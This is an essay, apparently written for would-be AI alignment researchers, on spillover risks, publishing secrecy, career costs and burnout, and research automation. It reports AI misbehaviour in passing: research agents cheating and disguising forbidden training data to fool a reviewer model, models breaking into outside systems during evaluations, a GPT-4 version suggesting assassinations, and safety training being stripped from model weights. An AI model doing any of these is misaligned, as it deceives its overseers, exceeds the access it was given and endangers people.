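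The post's main example of caution hurting a company is Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Department of Defense. This shows that refusing a powerful customer can hurt a company, but it is little evidence that adopting a safety method from a research paper would. Critics also can't easily blame the same result for both uneven adoption and capability spillover, because if RLHF made models much easier to sell, the companies that adopted it gained an advantage.

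The fourth premise partly depends on the second, because even a reckless company has little reason to refuse a safety measure that places no burden on it. Research that makes safety measures less burdensome should therefore narrow the gap between companies, while research that only adds another slow test could widen it unless regulators require the test.

### Obedience to the wrong people

Even a perfectly aligned system can serve a government that wants to surveil its citizens. Guest and colleagues point out that better alignment would make the system more helpful to the government and less risky for it to use.

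Alignment usually reduces misuse of commercial chatbots because developers want their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. This protection is fragile if outsiders can get the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. By 2023, researchers with access to a language model's weights could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

A model can also be aligned in one respect and not in another. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then trained it to avoid harm. When a red-teamer posed as an anti-AI radical, the first version suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. OpenAI does not seem to have meant to release that version, but the example shows how training a model to be helpful, without also training it to avoid harm, can make misuse easier.

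Some people have a more extreme worry, that alignment research could produce a "near miss." A powerful system that was indifferent to people might kill them all, but one that valued human life and badly misunderstood human welfare might keep people alive in misery. This would require a very particular mistake in a system powerful enough to impose it on everyone. The worry is a reason to be careful about giving a system ambitious aims, but it is very speculative and has little bearing on most current research, such as testing whether a model lies.

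Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks no alignment result is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. Developers can use an obedient system to help them build an unsafe one. Interpretability tools can help them understand their models and so improve them faster, and an honest system can give honest answers to someone building something dangerous. He also thinks alignment advances almost always bring AGI closer, because companies quickly use them in products and internal tools.

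He does not think that reaching AGI sooner is always worse, because a later AGI might arrive in a world with far more computing hardware and improve more abruptly. So he offers no list of safe topics, and tells researchers to work out who will receive their results and what those people will do with them. This advice is sound but hard to follow, especially for a newcomer who doesn't yet know the field.

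### Publishing results and keeping them secret

Publishing a result makes it available to people who will misuse it as well as to people who will build on it. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, but say this will often be the wrong choice because secrecy makes it harder for others to check or build on a finding.

In 2018, MIRI tried secrecy on a larger scale, deciding to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to publish them. A person involved later said MIRI had feared that the way Soares and Yudkowsky thought about AI would spread to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. The person concluded that there had been too little evidence for this and that MIRI should have shared more.

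*I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes this remark in a broader complaint that fear of speeding up AI has paralysed alignment researchers. The people building advanced systems can't use alignment work that is hidden from them. Researchers who avoid every topic that might help capabilities may also avoid the most promising ones, because learning how to align a general intelligence will probably teach them something about how to build one. The post argues that a minor slowdown isn't worth these losses, but it never estimates how long the slowdown would be.

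We can make a rough comparison by assuming, as before, that there are ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved their progress, safety research would lose half its output to prevent a capabilities speed-up of well under 10%. Soares could object that losing a little time may matter more than losing a lot of research that can be done in parallel. But even he wants secrecy mainly for results that are especially likely to hasten AGI, and few papers contain such results.

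One researcher who replied to the post decides case by case whether to publish an idea. Some ideas matter only if they are true, and in that case anyone building AGI will have to discover them. The researcher keeps such ideas private until someone else publishes them, then discusses the safety work that depends on them. This seems better than a general rule for or against publishing, though the researcher finds the decisions stressful and never knows whether they were right.

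Some research can do harm before anyone publishes it. An AI agent that can run code and use the internet may reach computers outside the experiment. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. A beginner working alone usually has less powerful tools, but has nobody to check the set-up. Authorisation and a properly isolated test environment therefore matter even for a small project.

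### What applies to a beginner

A beginner's first project is unlikely to change how fast companies develop AI. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, and that it sped AI up by a few days in total. If that means three days, a beginner with a thousandth of his effect would speed AI up by about four minutes.

This doesn't show that the beginner should go ahead, because the benefit may also be a thousandth as large, which would leave the balance between benefit and harm unchanged. The choice of topic can change that balance somewhat. Guest and colleagues suggest several topics that might reduce risk much more than they increase usefulness, such as detecting when a model behaves in an unfamiliar way, or deliberately creating small examples of dangerous misalignment to study. Companies have less commercial reason to pay for this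 work. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with its examples, so the list isn't settled.

A few kinds of harm don't depend on how experienced the researcher is. Someone with no special skill can discover a way around a chatbot's safeguards and post it online, where anyone can use it until the developer fixes the fault. Beginners should worry more about mistakes like this than about accidentally inventing a technique as influential as RLHF.

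### Whether to work at an AI company

The balance can change much more when a beginner takes a job, because the employer decides what happens to the results. A method that nobody would read about on a personal website could reach millions of users if its inventor worked at a leading AI company.

Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or strengthens society's institutions and defences elsewhere. He thinks strengthening society elsewhere is nearly always better. He also believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. Soares thinks a large percentage of the people who do capabilities work at the leading companies and justify it partly as a way to help alignment are currently doing more harm than good.

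*I Would Have Solved Alignment* defends working at these companies. They employ alignment researchers whom other organisations can't afford to hire, and give them access to advanced models, computing power and the people who build the systems. If everyone concerned about AI risk left, the companies would still exist but would have fewer staff who cared about it. Governments might also take the danger less seriously, since warnings by prominent AI researchers draw much of the attention it gets.

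If a newcomer turns down a job at a company, a strong runner-up would probably do much of the same good and harm. This weakens both positions, and the harm that would happen anyway doesn't count towards h in the earlier formula. A newcomer makes more difference by doing something the runner-up wouldn't, such as refusing to help present a poor test result as a good one. Few newcomers have the standing to change a company's decisions this way, so the argument for influencing a company from inside is stronger for senior people.

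A researcher's employer can therefore matter more than their topic. Two people might run the same tests for deception, one at the company that built the model and the other at an independent auditor. The company's employee probably has better access to the model but reports to a manager who wants to release the product. Guest and colleagues expect auditors to have less incentive to find that a system is safe. But working outside the companies doesn't eliminate spillover, because an auditor can help a company sell its model, and a company can use a non-profit's published methods for free.

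Before accepting a job, a newcomer can ask who decides what happens after a bad test result, whether staff may publish it, and whether the team has ever delayed a release. The researcher who replied to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* recommends asking more questions after starting, such as what the work actually involves, whether the newcomer is arguing for the safety measures they meant to support, and whether colleagues are changing the newcomer's views in ways they would not endorse.

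## What the attempt can cost the person

Newcomers to alignment study without pay, fill in applications and sometimes move to another country long before anyone offers them a job. Many do this while believing that AI may kill everyone they know. Most of the evidence on how this can hurt them is personal testimony, along with one small survey and a set of interviews.

### Lost income, short grants and moving

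For an experienced engineer, the largest cost is usually the salary she gives up. At the Bay Area median of $222,000, six months of full-time study would cost her $111,000 before tax. A paid fellowship reduces the loss. She would give up about $51,000 in salary over twelve weeks, and the MATS stipend would cover all but about $36,000 of that. Housing and meals would reduce the gap further. A student who would otherwise work in a café for the summer would make more money from the fellowship.

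Independent researchers often live from one grant to the next. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, an older account, describes nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, after which two funds rejected further applications. The researcher had settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without a grant. Nine months at that rate average $3,750 a month over a year, before tax. The researcher needed to work remotely, knew of no alignment organisation that would allow it, and left the field.

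The field has more money now, but temporary work is still common. MATS tracked 18 fellows for five months after their funded extensions. About six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three had jobs at established organisations, and three were unemployed. Eighteen people are too few to give reliable rates. In the larger analysis of fellowship alumni, 11% went on to another fellowship.

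Moving to the Bay Area or London is a further expense, and some people have to travel before they have an offer, because a few employers hold multi-day, in-person work tests. A student may enjoy three months in another city, but a homeowner has to keep paying her mortgage while she is away, and her partner might lose a job if they moved permanently.

### What people who tried it report

Several recent accounts come from generalists, the field's term for people whose skills lie outside research and policy, such as in design, events or operations. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of treating her paid web design work "like a side project". She redesigned one organisation's events page and another's whole website without pay, took courses, had two career advice calls and went to a conference in London. Advisers told her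 the field needed her skills. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

Her readers had similar stories. One had been unemployed for 15 months and spent more than six of them looking for an operations job that would do good. Another had more than 20 years in communications and had also heard that the field needed her, but had seen no sign of a shortage. A third said her career mentor was leaving the field because she had a family and needed an income. People who found work quickly had less reason to reply, so these comments can't show how often such attempts fail.

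Marais has also heard rumours of exploitation. Worried people want to help, they need to do free work before anyone will pay them, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. Advisers repeatedly told her to write in public, but she doubts this is a good use of time for someone in operations. Ben West, who hires generalists, agreed and said that applicants should show success at the job they want.

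Chapman had a better result, described in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*. He was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant in 2023 and had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours, or more than 18 full working weeks, on courses, conferences, meetings with some 140 people and 21 job applications. An update to the piece reports that he became operations director of MATS in June 2025. He brought 30 years of leadership experience to a management post, so his success is weak evidence of a beginner's chances in research.

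People with research training struggle too. *job diary* (2026), by a doctoral student due to graduate that May, calls finding alignment work "super challenging".

The most systematic evidence comes from recent interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals had about 15 years' experience on average, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on the attempt. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three won transition grants or paid fellowships. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 had at some point felt they could not keep going. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the interviewers about hiring problems, which probably attracted people with complaints.

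### Strain and burnout

Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, discusses a survey of people working on AI, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes. Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, ran it with his team. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field. They chose from a list of difficulties, and the median respondent chose six. 80,000 Hours gives these figures in its transcript of the interview:

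| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

About half (52%) said these problems harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

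The percentages could be too high for the field as a whole, since people who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about struggling. They could also be too low, because people who had already burned out and left probably didn't take part. The percentages probably also leave out people still trying to enter the field. The published figures don't separate AI safety from the other causes, and *Knowing too much alone*, which examines distress in AI safety and governance, found no study of that group.

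It is also unclear how much of the strain comes from thinking about catastrophe. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey. Presumably most of the postdocs didn't think their subject could cause a catastrophe. Short contracts, long hours and competition for status could explain much of the distress in both groups. One critic of this comparison replied that academia is badly paid and insecure while AI safety is well funded, so similar rates of distress suggest that the subject itself adds to the strain. But newcomers to AI safety mostly get insecure work, even though the field is well funded.

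The subject itself seems to distress some people. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on risks from AI, and they described patients in a constant low-level state of emergency who follow every new model release and feel that they can't stop working. Greenberg compares this to a friend who is afraid of flying and checks the weather before every trip. The friend flies regularly but never becomes less afraid, because he learns from each safe flight only that flying is safe if he checks. Reading every piece of AI news can keep fear going in the same way, and it rarely reveals a new danger.

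People can also feel guilty because, as one survey respondent wrote, the need is unlimited and so "no amount of work registers as enough". Some then work frantically until they collapse, recover and start again. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* gives the example of Alex, an engineer at a company that tries to slow ageing. He expects AI either to destroy humanity or to cure ageing anyway, so he decides his job is meaningless and quits. Alex is an illustration, not a documented case, but his reasoning shows how a belief about AI can lead someone to give up a good job with nothing to replace it.

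Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family ranked highest when Greenberg asked people what had helped. Respondents also advised newcomers to get help at the first signs of burnout and to keep friends outside the field. Keeping such friends is harder after a move to the Bay Area, where Greenberg found that people at social events could talk only about AI. He was promoting a self-help book in the interview, but people can follow this advice without buying it.

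### Whether anxious people should step back

One essay for would-be researchers argues that stress is a bad reason to start learning about alignment, because people who read about it in a panic retain little and become more anxious. Even calm study has diminishing returns for someone who won't make a major contribution, and there are other useful things to do, such as relieving researchers of practical burdens. The essay advises readers to look after themselves first and then choose work away from the front line. It argues that people are responsible for the results they achieve, not for how hard they push themselves.

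Others find that work makes them feel better. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for people whose mental health had improved. A plausible explanation comes from behavioural activation, a well-supported treatment for depression in which patients schedule activities they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing from them. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted, which makes it easier to do the next one.

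This reply shows only that purposeful activity can help, not that the activity has to be research. An anxious person could get the same relief from organising events or helping a campaign for a few hours a week. Applying for fellowships may not bring any relief, because an applicant can spend months on it without doing anything useful. *Stop applying and get to work* describes seven months of applications that became discouraging. The author then began offering specific, free help to existing projects, and found it comforting to ask whether something would be useful instead of how it would look.

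Stepping back, perhaps only for a while, seems right for anyone who is losing sleep, neglecting other people or studying mainly to calm their fear. Someone who is coping and enjoys technical work has no reason to give it up just because the subject is grim.

### Limiting the loss in advance

The cheapest way to limit the risk is to keep a job and try the work in the evenings. A reader of *Stop applying and get to work* thought most people could find four to eight hours a week. At eight hours a week, reproducing a machine-learning paper could take about nine months, and Chapman's 740 hours would take about 21 months. This is slow, especially for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, but a person who dislikes the work can stop without having lost any salary. Evening work doesn't suit everyone. One full-time software engineer who volunteers for a project on AI and animals is proud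 of the work but struggles to contribute much.

*Stop applying and get to work* recommends unpaid work only to people with enough money to support themselves. Another reader suggested having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year longer, because worrying about money makes the work worse. Someone who spends $4,000 a month and plans to take nine months off would therefore need $60,000 to $84,000. AI could also disrupt the job market before the person returns to it, which is a reason to choose the higher figure. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, can make savings last longer by providing free or cheap food and lodging to people working to improve the world.

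A stopping date matters because a person who thinks everyone's life is at stake can justify any further sacrifice. One reader had worked full time without a salary for five years and used up most of their savings. They seemed content, partly because they expected not to need the money after superhuman AI arrived, but they will need it if they are wrong.

Rejections can help an applicant set the date for stopping or changing approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 10% chance at each application, or a weak one, with a 1% chance. The first application has a 5.5% chance of success. After 20 rejections, the applicant is probably a weak candidate, and the next application has only about a 2% chance. But Chapman had made 21 applications by the end of 2024 and found his post the following year. It would be better to count encouraging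 signs as well as rejections, such as reaching final interviews or having a researcher ask for more work. An applicant who has none of these by the chosen date should stop or change approach.

Newcomers can also limit the loss by learning skills that other employers value, such as programming, machine learning and project management. Familiarity with alignment theories and vocabulary is worth much less outside the field.

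### A student, an engineer and a parent

A student gives up little income and can move easily, but leaving university may leave them with debt and no degree. Readers of *Stop applying and get to work* mostly advised students to finish, partly because a university offers computing power and professors who may give advice. One also recommended working at least six months in an ordinary job with a boss before attempting self-funded research, since new graduates often haven't learned how to work. A student who follows this advice and then spends a year on alignment without success is still young and employable.

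A mid-career engineer loses far more salary but usually has savings and can return to her old occupation. Her main risk is resigning too early. She can reproduce a paper in her spare time and apply for jobs while employed, then leave when she has an offer or a grant. If she can't make progress in the evenings, she could try a few months of unpaid leave, which would cost her less than quitting.

A parent with a mortgage can't live on uncertain grants. One reader had seen people pressured by others in the field to quit their jobs or studies to prove their commitment, although quitting would have left their families in financial difficulty. Another advised anyone with dependants to concentrate on earning, and either save to fund their own research later or give perhaps 10% of their income to support someone else's. A third preferred donating, because work done now is worth more than work done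 years later, and a grantmaker has already judged the recipient worth funding.

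## Whether AI systems are taking over beginners' tasks

Beginners in alignment research usually start by rerunning a published experiment, training a small model on new data, or scoring a model's answers on a test that somebody else designed. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use the web unattended, are better at this kind of work than at most other parts of research. If they can do all of it by 2028, a newcomer who has studied in the evenings for two years will have learned to do work that a program can do at a cost of a few dollars an hour.

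David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that AI takes over a task sooner when people can specify it clearly and check the result easily, when feedback comes quickly, when there are many training examples, and when the task doesn't combine many fields. Running an experiment to a set plan meets most of these conditions. In March 2026 he expected such work to be almost completely automated within 6 to 12 months, and advised against hiring or funding people mainly to do it. He thought that turning a vague worry into a precise question would depend on human judgement for at least 18 months, and that choosing which research directions matter would probably be automated last.

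### Agents against ten known faults

The strongest evidence that agents can do alignment experiments comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents worked on ten faults that researchers can already measure.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
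| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
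| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, starting from a shared survey of the literature. Each agent chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the score and code where the other four could build on them. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

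The agents could not train the model on answers from themselves or any stronger model, or use questions from the benchmarks. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code before each run and blocked methods that broke these rules. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

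share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so success on one could not make up for failure on another. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of three gaps gets zero, while one that closes half of each gets 50%.

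For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people through Surge AI, a company that recruits experts. All 28 had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training method and its data, under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to find papers and help write the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert checked each proposal. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented each one and trained the model three times.

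The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents would cost roughly $130 over that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs. A human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

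Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw that result would probably train the model more gently and try again, which the agents were able to do. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their sample.

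### Whether the agents needed human ideas

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 runs a human idea to implement and improve, and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In case variety mattered more than any particular suggestion, the researchers then gave each agent in teams of five a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks. These teams started with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

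Every agent had read papers by human researchers, so this shows that another suggestion from an experienced person added little to what was already in the literature, not that human ideas are useless. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method took nearly the same approach. Both involved training the model to answer a question under pressure as it would when asked plainly.

People had still chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and those choices mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and made the model worse on a third. The agents had improved the score without fixing the fault, so somebody had to know to use more than one benchmark.

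Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen took part through its fellowship programme, so two of the three researchers have some interest in showing that Anthropic's models can do alignment work. Wen is at UC Berkeley. The three have published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can check the results.

### When nobody has written the test

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent, also using Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, a separate GPU budget and access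 to the web. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. Kirgis and colleagues fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

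The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ones when those tests failed, and wrote papers about negative results. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though this agent spent all its money in just over two days.

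Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and one had no figures in its main text, so a more sympathetic grader would probably have rejected them too. Africa graded the paper on personas, so the result isn't fully independent support for his forecast. Newer models may do better.

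Neither experiment compared agents with beginners. Chen's human researchers were experienced, and Kirgis's agents had to meet the standard of a top conference. A beginner might also choose poor data, commit too early and answer serious criticism with caveats. The rejected papers show that research still needs good judgement, which a newcomer may not have yet.

Detailed human direction did help in another setting. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents at Meta create benchmarks for testing AI researchers. A lower score means a harder and more informative benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on a benchmark that an agent had designed alone. On a benchmark about judging whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Claude scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent one sentence of direction, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification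 and selected the source material. The difference was smaller on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where the score was 90.7 with one sentence of direction and 84.4 with the detailed direction.

The comparison with no human help is rough, since it rests on one run in which the agent chose its own topic. But the difference from Chen's result makes sense, because Chen's agents already had a good definition of success and only needed a method, whereas Li's agents had to work out what to measure. One sentence of advice helped them little, and the detailed advice that did help took expertise to write.

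### What employers expect

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 already lacked the staff to supervise juniors, and they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected more demand for research taste, strategic judgement, work with people, and the ability to direct AI systems. At the time, most technical organisations still wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda, but a majority expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years.

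They also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent what to change. Juniors often accept the code because it runs, and build on it until somebody has to rewrite all of it. This would widen the gap between beginners and experts, even if both became faster.

These are employers' expectations, and they may be wrong. When a reader asked how accurate MATS's similar report from 2024 had proved, John Teichman, who did the interviews, replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. He thought the main types of role were still recognisable but that the emphasis was shifting. He said AI companies still wanted people to run experiments, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years.

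If AI systems are taking over beginners' tasks, the field has a training problem. Researchers have usually learned which experiments are worth running by running many, including bad ones. An organisation that gives this work to AI agents saves money now but may have nobody to promote later. That shortage matters a great deal if humans still set research directions in 2035, and much less if AI can also do that by 2030.

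### The case that the tools help beginners

The same automation could also let more people into AI research. Programming has kept out many people with good questions, and Kirgis's agents did the programming unaided. A psychologist who wants to know whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users could design the study and have an agent write the code. At Chen's price, an agent would cost $12 for a three-hour evening, plus computing. Africa advises against hiring for execution, but he wants people who are good at directing AI and suggests looking at managers who know how to organise people's work.

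Partial automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. In Qureshi's interview, Benjamin Todd points out that the number of radiologist jobs has grown even though AI can read scans, because analysing images takes only about a third of radiologists' time. He also says that engineers who review AI-written code are busier than ever. The comparison with radiologists fits a research lead better than a junior. If coding takes a third of a lead's time and AI does all of it, she can do at most 50% more of everything else. If coding takes 90% of a junior's time, one junior could do the work of ten, and employers would have to want ten times as much research to keep all ten.

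Somebody also has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but some agents disguised forbidden training data to get past the reviewer. Li and colleagues found that current agents aren't good enough at locating this kind of cheating in research. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching a telecom company's support tickets, reports that agents often need human "babysitting", though it says newer systems may not.

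A careful beginner can do some of this checking, such as repeating a run with a different random seed, testing the trained model on a benchmark the agent never used, and comparing the training data with the test questions. Each check would also teach her something about research. But she may not notice that an experiment measures the wrong thing, which was the problem with many of the chatbot-assisted projects that newcomers sent to LessWrong. AI also does the simpler checks. In Kirgis's experiments, the lead agent caught all five false or misleading reports that its helper agents produced. Someone who can only repeat a run and compare the numbers therefore mostly offers skills that AI already has, as does someone who can only write code.

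### Three months and three years

How much this matters to a newcomer depends on when they could start and how fast AI develops. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a fast forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the project, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later update from the project moved its timelines slightly earlier. Todd describes a slower scenario, a plateau lasting decades.

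Suppose a newcomer's ability to run experiments is worth 1 unit a year until AI can do that work, and 0.2 units a year afterwards for whatever checking remains. The table shows the total value of their work until October 2036 if AI can do it from mid-2028 (the fast case) or can't do it at any point in that period (the slow case). The values are invented, and Kokotajlo's milestone is about software engineering, not alignment research.

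| When the person becomes useful | Fast: mid-2028 | Slow: not before October 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| In three months (January 2027) | 3.15 | 9.75 |
| In three years (October 2029) | 1.4 | 7 |

In the slow case, the person who needs three years contributes about 70% as much as the quick starter. In the fast case, she contributes less than half as much, and nothing if agents also do the checking, though the quick starter would still have done 18 months of full-value work.

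But the table assumes that both people learn only to run experiments. If the slower person spent the three years developing judgement that was still worth 0.8 units a year after 2028, she would contribute 5.6 units in the fast case, more than the quick starter. What she learns could therefore matter more than how long it takes. However, nobody knows how long judgement will keep its value. Africa's 18 months end in September 2027, two years before she would be ready, and he thinks some of this work could be automated earlier if AI reasoning suddenly improved.

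AI may take over beginners' mathematical work not long after their experimental work. Africa tentatively expected routine theoretical work to take 6 to 12 months longer to automate than experiments, partly because the best models at the time solved only about half the easier problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which publishes the collection, declared even its hardest tier saturated. FrontierMath tests whether models can solve stated problems, not whether they can find the right ones, but a beginner's first theoretical tasks are usually stated problems too.

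Someone who could be useful in three months has good reason to try now under either forecast. 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers can already apply for jobs running experiments, even without a machine learning background. One of its advisers thinks driven people from many backgrounds could move into AI safety within three months, though this includes jobs outside research, and some people would first need a year in an intermediate job. In the fast case, someone who waited a year to become a slightly stronger applicant would use up two thirds of their 18 months.

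A person three years away from doing research has less reason to follow a long syllabus in the hope of a job. She could let agents write most of the code from the start, learn enough programming and statistics to catch their mistakes, and spend more of her time deciding what to test and finding out whether she was right. A doctorate is long but still fits this approach, because students do research with a supervisor well before they graduate. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most safety research. If so, safety would need human researchers for longer than capabilities, but those researchers would have less time to finish their work.

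She can also reconsider as the evidence changes. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. If the original authors start accepting the agents' work, she should no longer count on human judgement still being needed after AI systems take over the coding.

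## What outsiders can realistically contribute

AI agents can already do much of the routine work in alignment research. Outsiders therefore contribute most, often through work that isn't research, when they have something agents and existing researchers lack, such as clinical knowledge, experience managing people, or the time to check a result nobody else has checked.

### Engineers: replications, tools and evaluations

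An engineer who wants to replicate a result starts by running the original code and comparing her numbers with the published ones. She then changes something the original researchers kept fixed. In the owl experiment at Anthropic, for example, a preference passed between models only if they had the same base model. She could test whether this holds for newer models.

Even a small replication can expose a weak result. Suppose a training method raises a model's honesty score from 60% to 66% on a test of 200 questions. If the method did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If a newcomer writes 1,800 more questions and the gap stays at six points, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

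Rerunning published code on a new model may take a few weekends, while rebuilding a paper from scratch can take the few hundred hours that Google DeepMind suggested. The original researchers are the best people to check the replication because they can compare her code with theirs. The pilot survey found no independently verified alignment papers, which shows that replications are needed but doesn't show that anyone will read them. She should ask the original researchers what they would most like repeated before she starts.

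It is easier to tell whether people use a contribution to research software. For instance, outsiders have added tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. An engineer can fix a bug in a project like this within days, and if the maintainers accept her change after review, her code runs in other people's experiments. This is also the kind of work Anthropic's hiring manager wanted to see from applicants.

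*How can average people contribute to AI safety*, a LessWrong post for concerned readers who are not researchers, recommends writing literature reviews and running existing evaluations, such as the Situational Awareness Dataset, on leading models. Repeating a public test takes little skill and AI agents can do it too, so an engineer adds more by building a test that draws on her own experience. If she has worked on payment systems, she could give an AI agent a simulated refund queue, make some transactions fail, and see whether it reports the failures or hides them. She would have to define precisely what counts as hiding a failure, run the test hundreds of times, and ask a second person to score a sample of the results without seeing her scores.

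### Mathematicians: problems with answers that others can check

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety to take on eight open problems in fields from logic to geometry. He also maintains a public repository of further problems, which he called a work in progress when he released it.

The easiest of the eight to explain comes from a video game experiment in which researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right instead of to reach the coin, which became obvious when the researchers moved the coin.

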